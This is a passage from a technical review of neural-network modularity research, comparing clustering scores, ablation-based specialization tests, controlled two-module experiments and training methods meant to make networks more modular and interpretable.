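| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 (1.21) | 1.89 (1.13) | 1.72 (1.04) | 1.82 (1.07) |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 (1.06) | 1.87 (1.05) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 (0.93) | 1.30 (0.98) | – | – |

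Every Fisher statistic is above 0.98, but many of the effects are below 1. This combination arises when a minority of groups are exceptional and the rest are unremarkable. If four groups out of ten are more important than all their random counterparts and the other six are less important than all of theirs, the Fisher statistic is 1.49, close to the 1.50 for VGG on CIFAR-10. Hod and colleagues accept this and present clustering as a way to screen a network for groups worth a closer look. An analyst can use it for that, but cannot assume that any given cluster is a functional part.

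The clusters showed almost no coherence with respect to classes. Ablating a cluster usually spread the damage across classes more evenly than ablating random units did, so these networks do not have separate clusters for trucks and cats. The clusters seem to represent visual features that several classes use.

Hod and colleagues conclude that all the clustering methods work about equally well, but for VGG on CIFAR-10, clusters based on activities were far more coherent than clusters based on weights. When they clustered each layer separately, the Fisher statistic was 2.67 for activities and 1.00, no better than chance, for weights. Activities take more work to use than weights because they require running the network on data.

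Redundancy could explain part of these results. Units that are near-copies end up in one cluster, respond to the same image and may do a lot of damage when they are removed together, but they are hardly a module in the engineer's sense. Hod and colleagues reply that clusters based on activities should pick up more redundancy than clusters based on weights, but did not reliably score higher. They also compare networks trained with and without dropout and an L2 penalty, but the comparison is unreliable as published. The tables list identical figures for two different experiments on the networks trained without them, probably because of a copying error.

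Their clearest example of an understandable cluster comes from networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. Nearly all first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so less. But the task had two obvious parts, and these clusters received their input directly from the pixels.

Comparing the two studies also gives a rough check on whether the shuffle test predicts functional importance. In similar networks, Filan and colleagues found that none of the small convolutional networks and only one of five VGG networks passed the shuffle test, yet both designs have importance statistics above chance. ResNet-18 passed, but its importance statistic of 1.42 is lower than the VGG networks' 1.50. Five designs are too few to measure a correlation, but a network can evidently fail the shuffle test and still contain functionally important clusters.

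### Grouping units by causes or by effects

Of Hod and colleagues' two properties, coherence depends on what activates a unit, and importance depends on what the unit affects. Lange and colleagues showed that grouping units by what activates them produces different modules from grouping them by what they affect.

Suppose two units respond to the same curved stroke in a handwritten digit, but one is evidence for a 3 and the other for an 8. Grouping by causes puts them together because they respond almost identically to images, but grouping by effects may separate them because they affect the output differently.

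Lange and colleagues call measures of the causes "upstream" and measures of the effects "downstream", and used two of each:

- Covariance (upstream) is high if the two units' activities vary together across images.
- Input sensitivity (upstream) is high if changes to the same pixels affect both units.
- Output sensitivity (downstream) is high if changes to the two units shift the network's outputs in similar ways.
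- The loss Hessian (downstream) is high if a change to one unit alters how much the network's error depends on the other.

Lange and colleagues used a raw and a normalized version of each measure, eight in all. For every hidden layer, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q under each measure, then scored the similarity between groupings from 0 (unrelated) to 1. Groupings from upstream measures were usually similar to each other, as were those from downstream measures, but similarity between the two families was low. Because different groupings can have equally high Q, Lange and colleagues also took the grouping found with one measure and computed its Q under another. The division between the families remained in this test and also appeared in wider and deeper networks.

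The downstream measures largely agreed with one another even in untrained networks, so their agreement is not evidence that a network has learned modules. The upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families, and Lange and colleagues think it plausible that they would agree more in larger models or on more structured tasks.

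For interpretability, a network therefore has no single correct division into modules, even when researchers agree to use Q as the score. Grouping units by what they detect gives a different division from grouping them by their effect on the output. The second division matters more for removing an unwanted behaviour. A high Q for one grouping does not establish that the network is modular under the other.

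### What regularization does to Q

Dropout and weight penalties are forms of regularization, which restricts training to try to prevent overfitting. Lange and colleagues made four predictions about their effects, all of which were wrong to some degree. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, an L2 penalty to hardly change Q, an L1 penalty to raise it, and all eight measures to behave alike.

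For the main experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They used 30 settings of dropout and weight penalties and trained nine networks with each. They discarded the 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80 per cent and kept 249.

Dropout raised Q most, especially on the upstream measures. Because the number of clusters hardly changed, Lange and colleagues attribute the rise to near-copies. The L2 penalty also raised Q, but the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect. In layers of 256 units, dropout's advantage was much smaller, and strengthening the L1 penalty did raise Q on the downstream measures, up to the point where it damaged learning. In networks with five hidden layers, dropout affected upstream scores most in the early layers and downstream scores most in the later ones. The ranking of training methods by modularity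 thus depends on the width of the network, the layer and the measure.

### Scores and test accuracy

Lange and colleagues show how accuracy changes with regularization, but give no correlation between Q and test accuracy. Their 249 networks would not be well suited to calculating one, because the regularization settings changed both quantities at once and the 80 per cent cut-off removed the networks that had learned least.

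Filan and colleagues' results show how easily such a correlation can mislead. They list the n-cut and accuracy of the six ImageNet models:

| Model | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 68.2% |
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 70.8% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 74.8% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 77.6% |

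Accuracy rises with each decrease in n-cut, with a correlation of −0.97. But the n-cuts of the shuffled copies also correlate at −0.97 with the accuracy of the original models. Since shuffling destroys the learned arrangement of weights, the learned clusters add nothing to the prediction here. The more accurate models have architectures and sets of weights that divide into clusters more easily even when shuffled.

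Training methods can produce a correlation between modularity and accuracy in either direction. On Fashion-MNIST, pruning plainly trained networks lowered the average n-cut, which indicates greater modularity, from 9.88 to 8.69 and raised test accuracy slightly, from 89.1 to 89.4 per cent. Adding dropout lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks further, to 8.11, but reduced accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Pooling pruned and unpruned networks could therefore suggest that modular networks are more accurate, while pooling networks with and without dropout could suggest that they are less accurate.

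It is fairer to compare networks trained on the same data with the same method. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* plots such networks in groups of ten and finds that n-cut is roughly independent of accuracy within each group. This is the best evidence here on whether the two are related among matched networks, but it is weak evidence that they are not. The networks within each MNIST and Fashion-MNIST group had nearly the same n-cut, which makes any relation hard to detect. Those trained on CIFAR-10 varied more, but with only ten networks in a group, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 85 networks to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

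An experiment with random data is harder to reconcile with modularity as a sign of generalization. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. Ten plainly trained networks memorized the whole set, and after pruning all ten passed the shuffle test. Their average n-cut was 8.75, between the 8.69 of comparable Fashion-MNIST networks and the 8.88 of MNIST networks. Networks trained on 60,000 random images, too many to memorize, did not become more modular than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore form when a network fits its training data, whether or not it has learned anything general.

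Filan and colleagues also tried to increase modularity directly. Before training fully connected networks on MNIST, they assigned the hidden units to ten groups at random, weakened the weights between groups and strengthened those within them. After training and pruning, the average n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, but test accuracy was almost the same, at 98.3 per cent instead of 98.4. The theory in the previous section would not predict a benefit here, since the groups had no relation to the task. The same method hardly affected the modularity of convolutional networks.

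### Scores and human analysis

None of these studies tested, across many networks, whether a modularity score correlates with the effort or success of human circuit analysis. Filan and colleagues measured weights and accuracy, and Lange and colleagues compared groupings. Hod and colleagues came closest, but they kept people out of the procedure so that it could run automatically. They also compared clusters with random groups inside each network and did not compare more modular networks with less modular ones. They caution that importance and coherence may not reliably indicate a function that people can understand, and their method does not identify what any cluster does.

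A direct test of whether modularity predicts interpretability would need many networks with the same architecture, training method and accuracy but different modularity scores. Analysts who did not know the scores would try to find the circuit for a given behaviour in each network. The experimenters would record how long this took and check the explanations, for example by asking the analysts to predict the effects of ablations they had not yet seen.

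## Small controlled networks with known modules

In a small controlled experiment, researchers build the network from separate modules, or the task from separate subtasks, before training begins. This gives them a list of known parts, so they can test whether each module ends up serving one subtask. Researchers who find a cluster in a trained image classifier have no such list to check it against.

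### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used this design to test whether structural modularity guarantees functional specialization. Their basic network has two modules of 25 neurons each, and every neuron connects to every other neuron in its module. Between the modules, a fraction p of the 625 possible connections exists in each direction, and the experimenters can set p to allow anywhere from one connection to all of them. The network is recurrent, so its neurons exchange signals over several time steps before it gives an answer.

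Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the digits are both even or both odd, the network must name one of them. Otherwise it must name the other. Béna and Goodman also train it on the reverse rule, so that neither digit has an advantage. The network has to recognize both digits, but the modules could divide the work almost completely. Each would recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit for odd or even.

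Newman modularity depends only on p in these networks:

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the two modules exists. With fewer of these connections, Q rises toward 0.5, its maximum for two equal modules. The formula counts connections and ignores their weights, so Q describes the network's design and stays the same throughout training, unlike the scores of trained networks in the previous section.

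Béna and Goodman measure specialization in three ways:

- **Probing.** They freeze the trained network and train a separate one to identify each digit from a single module's activity. If the module is specialized, this works only for its own digit.
- **Ablation.** They train a readout to identify both digits from the activity of both modules, then silence one module. If that module is specialized, accuracy falls on one digit and not on the other.
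- **Correlation.** They compare a module's activity on pairs of inputs that have one digit in common. A specialized module responds similarly whenever its own digit is the same, whatever the other digit is.

They rescale each result so that 0 is the baseline and 1 is perfect. For each module, they then subtract the value for the second digit from the value for the first. The network's specialization is half the absolute difference between the two modules' answers to this subtraction. For example, suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit 91 per cent of the time and the second 55 per cent. Chance is 10 per cent, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and subtracting gives 0.4. If the second module has the same results with the digits swapped, subtracting gives −0.4, and the network's specialization is 0.4.

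### Specialization only near the maximum of Q

On all three measures, specialization was still weak at values of Q above 0.4 and rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. Béna and Goodman located the rise more precisely in a 2021 preprint, using modules of 100 neurons. Specialization measured by probing and correlation rose only above a Q of 0.49. On a third measure, based on identifying the weights each subtask needs, it began to rise at about 0.4. Networks with a Q of 0.35 could have little or no specialization, even though Newman and Girvan considered values of 0.3 to 0.7 typical of networks with strong communities.

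The formula for Q shows how few connections these values allow:

| Q | Possible connections present (p) | Connections each way, 25-neuron modules | Connections each way, 100-neuron modules | Share of a module's connections that leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 18% | 110 | 1,765 | 15% |
| 0.40 | 11% | 69 | 1,111 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 5% | 33 | 526 | 5% |
| 0.49 | 1% | 6 | 101 | 1% |

Part of the sharp rise comes from the formula for Q. With 100-neuron modules, cutting the connections in each direction from 101 to 1 raises Q only from 0.49 to 0.4999, although it greatly reduces what the modules can exchange. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialization against p on a logarithmic scale. For networks like these, the number of connections between modules is a more useful measure than Q.

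A score with this kind of curve is uninformative over most of its range. Among networks with a Q between 0 and 0.4, a study would find almost no relation to specialization. It would find a correlation across the full range, but mainly because of a few extreme networks. Ordinary trained networks are far from that extreme. Even in Inception-V3, an average cluster sends 24 per cent of its weight outside the cluster. This figure is only roughly comparable with the 1 per cent in the table, because Inception-V3 had twelve clusters and its percentage refers to weight, but the gap is large.

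The most specialized networks were also less accurate, because test accuracy rose with p. Adding connections gives a network more parameters as well as more communication, so the networks in the experiment were not equal in ability.

Specialization may need such extreme sparsity because the modules have so little information to exchange. Identifying one of ten digits takes less than four bits, so a few connections can carry a digit's full identity as easily as its parity. Béna and Goodman suggest this explanation and propose a task in which experimenters could adjust how much information the modules must exchange. If the modules had to exchange more, specialization might occur with more connections between them, and therefore at a lower Q.

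### Resources, inputs and outputs

Béna and Goodman then varied the number of neurons in each module, the number of connections between modules and how often the two digits were the same. Modules specialized more when resources were scarce, but the resource that mattered most depended on the architecture. When each module received only its own digit, it was the number of connections, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules received both digits, it was module size. These modules specialized once a single module was too small to recognize both digits, though less strongly than modules with separate inputs.

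The inputs also had to be separable for the modules to specialize. If the two digits usually matched, recognizing one was enough to predict the other, and the modules did not specialize. They specialized more when Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set, probably because learning one set helped less with the other.

Specialization also depended on how the network produced its output. It was stronger when both modules fed a shared output layer, and stronger still when their signals first passed through a bottleneck of five neurons. When each module had its own output, the output with the highest value became the network's answer, and often a single module ended up determining every answer. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialized. Béna and Goodman point out that one module determining the answer while the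 other supplies context is also a division of labour, but their measures do not detect it.

Q captures none of this. Modules of 10 and 100 neurons have the same Q if p is the same, and Q does not depend on the inputs. Module depth also mattered in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), where networks with four separate modules feeding three fully connected layers were trained on a task made of four known functions. Modules at least two layers deep learned the correct functions up to a scale factor. When the modules were shallower, the later layers sometimes computed part of the functions instead.

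### Specialization over time

Structural scores also cannot track changes during a single run. Béna and Goodman measured specialization at every time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. With unchanging images, specialization dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provided new information at every step, it kept falling. In a third version, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. When the second appeared, each module specialized in its own digit, and specialization then declined as they exchanged information.

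These results also make the low specialization scores weaker evidence against separate processing than they first appear. In a network with separate inputs, a module has no information about the other digit until it receives a signal from the other module. After that, a probe may identify both digits from the module's activity even if the module did nothing to recognize the second, because probes detect the information a module holds, which can differ from what it computes. An analyst who traced the circuit for the first digit through time might still find most of it in the first module. This objection does not apply to networks in which both modules receive both digits, where specialization was lower still.

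### Known rules and perfect routing

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) controlled the subtasks more fully in an earlier study, *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, the input is two numbers and a label identifying the rule to apply. Each rule multiplies the numbers by its own two constants and adds the results. A task had between 2 and 32 rules. Mittal and colleagues designed similar tasks for recurrent networks and for attention, which many language models use to combine information from different positions in a text.

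They compared four systems with roughly the same number of parameters:

- A monolithic system is a single network that receives the numbers and the label.
- A modular system has as many modules as there are rules. Each module receives the whole input and produces an answer and a confidence score, and the system averages the answers, weighted by confidence.
- A label-routed system is the same except that the weighting depends only on the label, so the numbers cannot distract it.
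- An oracle-routed system has perfect specialization by design, because the experimenters assign each rule to its own module.

Training can go wrong in two ways. In collapse, some modules go unused. In poor specialization, several modules contribute to the same rule. Mittal and colleagues measure both, and for R equally common rules one measure of each is

worst-case collapse = 1 − R × (share of use of the least-used module)

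specialization error = 1 − I / log R

I is the mutual information between rules and modules, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. Both measures range from 0 (best) to 1. Suppose there are four rules and four modules. Two modules handle one rule each, a third handles two rules, and the fourth is never active. Worst-case collapse is then 1, but specialization error is only 0.25, because each rule still has a definite module. If all the modules contribute equally to every rule, worst-case collapse is 0 and specialization error is 1. Of two further measures, one compares module use with a perfect one-to-one assignment, and the other tests whether module use changes as the frequency of the rules changes.

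Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models. The oracle-routed system usually performed best. The modular system generally beat the monolithic one, but often by only a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic system did about as well or sometimes better. The benefit of perfect specialization grew with the number of rules, but so did collapse and specialization error in the systems that had to learn their own routing. Giving the router only the label helped a little.

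The comparison separates structure from specialization. None of the three modular systems has connections between its modules, so a score based on those connections would be the same for all of them. Their performance differed because they assigned rules to modules differently. This fits the theory of Jarvis and colleagues, in which modules help only if they match the parts of the task. The comparison also shows that the obstacle is learning, since the ordinary modular system can represent the oracle's solution but does not learn it in training.

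The same ranking held outside the training distribution, but these tests were mild. Mittal and colleagues tested the systems on longer sequences or on numbers with a larger spread, and report that the results were often strongly correlated with performance on familiar inputs. They did not withhold any combinations of rules from training. They also gave every system unlimited fresh data, so they did not test whether modularity helps when examples are scarce, where its benefit should be largest according to theoretical arguments. The number of modules always equalled the number of rules, an advantage that an engineer with an unknown task would not have.

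Later work has narrowed the gap by changing how modules learn their roles. The learning rule in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* performed nearly as well as a method that was given the correct part of the input for each module. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes modules compete for images and sends each image to only one of them. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the modules specialized strongly, and accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the modules were active during training, they also specialized but came to depend on one another. A specialized module may therefore not work alone, which is a problem for studying it in isolation.

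### Specialization without separate wiring

Specialization can also appear in networks with no built-in separation. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to remember two independent bits. They divided each network's neurons into two equal groups without restricting the connections between them, and added a training penalty for mutual information between the groups' activities. An index of how strongly the two groups' activities tracked different bits averaged 0.62 with the penalty and 0.07 without it, although it varied a lot between runs. All 20 networks in each condition learned the task.

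Tomoda and colleagues also calculated Q from the correlations between neurons' activities and from the weights. Modularity in the activities emerged earlier in training than modularity in the weights, which remained moderate. A score calculated from the weights early in training could therefore miss existing specialization. Together with Béna and Goodman's results, this means that structural modularity doesn't guarantee specialization or reliably show when it begins.

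Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) also used known subtasks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of binary numbers. The networks had no built-in modules, but most were trained with an L1 penalty. For each rule, the researchers kept the weights whose removal most changed the output for that rule, and removed the rest. The remaining subnetwork retained much of the accuracy on its own rule but did worse on the others.

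Their specialization score rises as each weight's influence is concentrated on fewer rules. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak penalty and 0.88 with one five times as strong. The first block remained relatively unspecialized because the rules share early processing. This supports Béna and Goodman's finding that scarcity promotes specialization, here with a limit on weights rather than on neurons or connections between modules. However, the subnetworks can overlap, which a structural score cannot represent if it assigns each unit to only one group.

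Dividing a network by units can completely fail to separate the parts that serve different tasks. Suppose one unit's activity is A + B and another's is A − B, where A serves one task and B serves another. Silencing either unit damages both tasks. But the sum of the two activities depends only on A and their difference only on B, so an experimenter can remove A or B separately by ablating the corresponding direction in the units' joint activity.

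Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of the network such that removing each one impaired one task and spared the other, and scored the separation on an index where 0 means none. One pair of tasks was responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. In networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, groups of units selected by their activity scored 0.00 on this pair, and a search for better groups reached only 0.08. Directions in the space of unit activity scored 0.37 when they had to be at right angles and 0.47 when they did not. Each method has more freedom than the one before, so some improvement is expected, but Saha and colleagues tested the effects of removal on held-out data.

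With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, groups of units already scored 0.59, so whether units are the right things to group depends on the activation function. None of the structural scores would detect the separation in the tanh networks, because they all group units.

### From two modules to unknown subtasks

The negative result is the easiest to apply to larger networks. Béna and Goodman chose a task that divides neatly in two and gave each module its own input, but high structural modularity still did not guarantee specialization. This rules out a general guarantee, and there is little reason to expect one for networks with messier tasks. Golechha and colleagues ran into the same problem when they trained networks to increase C.

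The threshold of 0.49 is much less likely to transfer. It comes from one task, one size of module and a Q that ignores the weights. Specialization in these networks also depended on all the conditions above. A large network with many tasks and little spare capacity might specialize at a far lower Q. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their simple setup may have prevented specialization, and that they may have missed functions spread across both modules because they examined only the two modules they built.

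More seriously, all these measures of specialization need a list of subtasks, and they give the wrong answer if the list is wrong. Suppose both modules receive both digits, and one works out whether their parities match while the other identifies the digits. The labour is clearly divided, but if both modules carry equal information about the two digits, the probing score is 0. In the toy task, an experimenter can notice the mistake and try another list. In a network whose subtasks are unknown, a score of 0 could mean either that the modules are not specialized or that the list leaves out the right subtasks.

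Small networks are therefore more useful for ruling out a modularity score than for validating one. If a score misses a division that experimenters built in, they have good reason to distrust it elsewhere, but success on a two-digit task is weak evidence that it will work on a large model. A stronger test would add several known subtasks to a larger network's training, leave the rest of the training unchanged, and check whether the modules the score identifies match those subtasks.

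## Experiments that train networks for modularity

Intervention experiments change how a network is trained and compare it with a normally trained one. Some researchers add a modularity score to the training objective. Others reward the use of one module at a time, similar weights in neighbouring units, or short connections, and then check whether modules appear.

### Raising the within-cluster weight share

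Golechha and colleagues train networks to increase C, the share of squared weight inside preassigned groups. They subtract it from the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = prediction error − λ Σ C(u)

The sum runs over the layers u that Golechha and colleagues want to make modular. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. λ sets how much modularity counts relative to accuracy. They give λ as 40 in one place and 20 in another, but say that their results are stable across a range of values.

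C also requires choosing groups. Finding them by spectral clustering gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared during training, so Golechha and colleagues divided each layer into consecutive blocks of equal size, usually four. This does no harm in a network trained from scratch, because hidden units are interchangeable before training. But the units of a finished language model already have roles, and arbitrary blocks group units without regard to those roles.

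Ordinary training gives low values of C. On CIFAR-10, splitting a layer into two groups by spectral clustering gave a C of about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. The table shows C for Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, before and after two passes of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with the modularity term.

| Groups | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
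| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The score is therefore easy to raise, but because C squares the weights, these values overstate how separate the groups are. With four groups, three quarters of the possible connections run between groups, and after fine-tuning these account for 3.4 per cent of the squared weight. A typical connection between groups is then about 11 per cent as strong as one within a group. If strengths vary in the same way between and within groups, about a quarter of the total unsquared weight still runs between groups.

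Golechha and colleagues also measured how far C could rise in GPT-2 small, an older language model, before performance suffered. They tested the feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately. In every layer but the first, the input weights reached a higher C than the output weights.

### Smaller circuits without more specialization

The clearest benefit appeared in a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with one convolutional layer followed by two hidden layers of 64 units. The modular part is the weights between the two hidden layers. Golechha and colleagues measured the effective circuit size for each of the ten classes and found that the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61.25 per cent more parameters than the modular network's. If every class showed the average change, the modular circuits would be 38 per cent smaller. Circuits also shrank on MNIST.

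Part of this reduction might be trivial, because the modularity term has already brought many weights close to zero. With four groups, 3,072 of the 4,096 weights between the two hidden layers connect different groups, but these are only 1.1 per cent of the network's roughly 267,000 parameters. Removing them could explain the whole reduction only if the modular circuits contained less than about 2 per cent of the network. If the circuits are larger, training must also have changed how the rest of the network computes.

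The evidence on specialization is much weaker. In the first version of the study, titled *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha and colleagues reported that one group of units was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. The group that mainly recognized ships also helped with airplanes and birds, which the researchers noted have pointed front ends. They reported an accuracy above 95 per cent for every class. Such a small network is unlikely to reach that accuracy on new images, so the figure probably refers to the training images.

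These examples came only from a modular network. If you divide 64 units into four blocks in any network, some blocks will matter more than others for particular classes, so the examples need a comparison with an ordinary network. When Golechha and colleagues made that comparison, the modules did not reliably specialize more than blocks in ordinary models.

Their test on GPT-2 small is hard to interpret. They fine-tuned two copies on Wikipedia text, one with the modularity term and one without, and divided each into four groups. For each test example that the intact model predicted correctly, they ran the model with only one group switched on at a time. They describe about 30 per cent of examples in the ordinary copy as relying on all four groups, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular copy.

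Golechha and colleagues explain their numbered categories of examples in two incompatible ways. In one, the number is how many groups the model needs to get an example right, so a low number means that the work is concentrated in one place. In the other, it is how many groups fail on the example when run alone, so a 1 means that three of the four groups can each handle it. On that reading, the modular model's groups are largely interchangeable, which is close to the opposite of specialization. It might also mean that the grouped layers matter little for these examples, since GPT-2's attention layers keep running throughout.

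They also looked for specialization by subject. They divided a Gemma model with about a billion parameters into four groups and switched the groups on and off while it answered chemistry questions, which they sorted into topics at two levels of detail. A division of labour should be easier to find in a subject with known branches than in general text. Even with these tests added, the later version of the study does not claim that training for C produces specialized modules.

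The two versions reach different conclusions, which matters for anyone citing this work. The early version concludes that the modularity term splits a layer into simpler and more interpretable clusters. The later version, neutrally titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reports smaller circuits, as expected, but not the expected increase in specialization. The method raised C in both versions, but Golechha and colleagues withdrew the inference from separate weights to separate functions. Béna and Goodman's two-module networks had already made that inference doubtful.

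### Routing each input to one module

Rossigneux and Haroun respond to that failure in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* by leaving the weights unconstrained and training for separate use. They also divide a layer into blocks, but for each image the network keeps only the block with the strongest activity and sets the others to zero. The training objective is

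loss = classification error + α ( average of H(q) − H(average of q) )

Here q gives each module a probability that rises with the strength of its activity on an image. H is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and highest when all modules have equal probability. Minimizing the first term concentrates the probability for each image on one module. Subtracting the second rewards even use of the modules across images, which stops one module from handling everything.

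Their main network has three convolutional layers and three hidden fully connected layers of 512 units (fc1, fc2 and fc3). They divided fc2 into four modules and trained the network on ImageNet-100. To measure specialization, they calculated the mutual information between an image's class and its most active module. The maximum with four modules is ln 4, or 1.39.

| Network | Accuracy | Information about class |
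|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| Trained to raise C | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| Routed | 57.8% | 0.649 |

Training on C hardly changed the information, while routing raised it about eighteenfold, to 47 per cent of the maximum, at similar accuracy. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The result also held in two larger networks, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, where routing gave values between 1.07 and 1.13 and accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary versions.

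The comparison is biased towards routing, however, because Rossigneux and Haroun trained only the routed network for something close to the measure on which it does best. Its two entropy terms together reward mutual information between images and modules. The result is still informative, because these terms never use the class labels. The network could have satisfied them by sorting images by brightness or background colour, but it sorted them partly by class.

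Further experiments suggest that the categories are somewhat stable. Rossigneux and Haroun trained separate networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28 per cent also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14 per cent by chance. For networks trained on C, however, the figure was 22 per cent, slightly below the chance level of 24. In single runs, routing fc1 reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, while routing fc2 or fc3 slightly raised it. Rossigneux and Haroun think the features in fc1, the earlier layer, are still too general for the network to send each image to one module without losing useful shared computation.

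### Two measures of specialization that disagree

Mutual information depends on which module is most active, so it does not establish that the network needs that module. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore also used ablation. They defined the owner of each class as the module that was most often the most active on that class's images. They then switched off one module at a time and compared the accuracy loss on the classes it owned with the loss on all others. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

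| Layer | Network | Classes owned by each module | Loss, own classes | Loss, other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | Ordinary | 39, 38, 15, 8 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| fc2 | Trained to raise C | 12, 16, 3, 69 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| fc2 | Routed | 25, 23, 24, 28 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| fc3 | Ordinary | 34, 10, 11, 45 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| fc3 | Trained to raise C | 4, 8, 2, 86 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
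| fc3 | Routed | 24, 25, 23, 28 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |

In fc2, the routed and ordinary networks have almost the same gap, although the routed network's modules carry far more information about class. The network trained on C has the largest gap, although it was barely specialized as measured by mutual information. In fc3, routing does best on both measures.

Rossigneux and Haroun discount the results for training on C because the ownership is so uneven. In fc2, one module owns 69 of the 100 classes and another only three. But a module can own most of the classes without being used much more than the others. In related runs, networks trained on C used their modules almost evenly from image to image. A module would own all 69 classes if, in each class, it were the most active on 28 per cent of the images and the other three modules on 24 per cent each.

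Uneven ownership inflates the gap. A module that owns only a few classes owns those on which it stands out, so removing it is likely to sharply reduce accuracy on them. Accuracy fell by 67 points on the three classes of the smallest module and by 47 to 52 points on the classes of the next two. But the imbalance cannot explain the whole result, because even the module with 69 classes had a gap of 14.1 points, larger than the overall gap in the ordinary or the routed network.

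Removing a module from fc2 does less damage overall in the routed network, so it is also reasonable to compare the networks by ratio instead of by the gap in points. The loss on a module's own classes was 2.0 times the loss on other classes in the routed network, 1.5 times in the ordinary network and 2.4 times in the one trained on C. By this measure routing does improve on ordinary training, but training on C still does better than routing in fc2.

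All the ablation figures come from one training run of each network, so the ranking could change with different random starting weights. They are too weak to overturn Golechha and colleagues' negative result, but they are a reason not to treat it as final. They also show that the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion about specialization, because a module's activity is different from its effect on the output. Lange and colleagues found a similar difference when they grouped units by causes and by effects.

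### Making neighbouring units similar

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested a penalty that contains no modules at all. They arranged units on a two-dimensional grid, like cells on the surface of a brain, and penalized differences between the weights of neighbours:

loss = classification error + α Σ ‖w(i) − w(j)‖²

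The sum runs over neighbouring units i and j, and w(i) is the list of unit i's weights. The penalty is meant to gather units with related functions in one region, so that analysts can study them together. Ranka and colleagues applied it in all twelve blocks of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100. They trained three networks at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

They tested whether small sets of units had a large effect on the network's answer. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that responded most strongly to it and copied those units' activity from an image of that class into a run on an image of another class. They measured how much the output changed, then divided this by the change from copying 16 random units.

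| Penalty strength α | Effect relative to random units | Single-unit selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 0.235 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 0.236 | 59.6% |

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Selectivity stayed flat, so the penalty did not make individual units easier to interpret. Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty reorganized circuits without disentangling individual neurons, and that tests on single neurons miss this kind of improvement. The strongest penalty also reduced accuracy by 1.6 points.

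The link to location is weak, however, because Ranka and colleagues chose the units by activity, not position. With the strongest penalty, the chosen units were on average 9.95 grid steps apart, compared with 10.60 without the penalty and 10.62 for random units. The penalty brought them only 6 per cent closer together, so they hardly form a local cluster.

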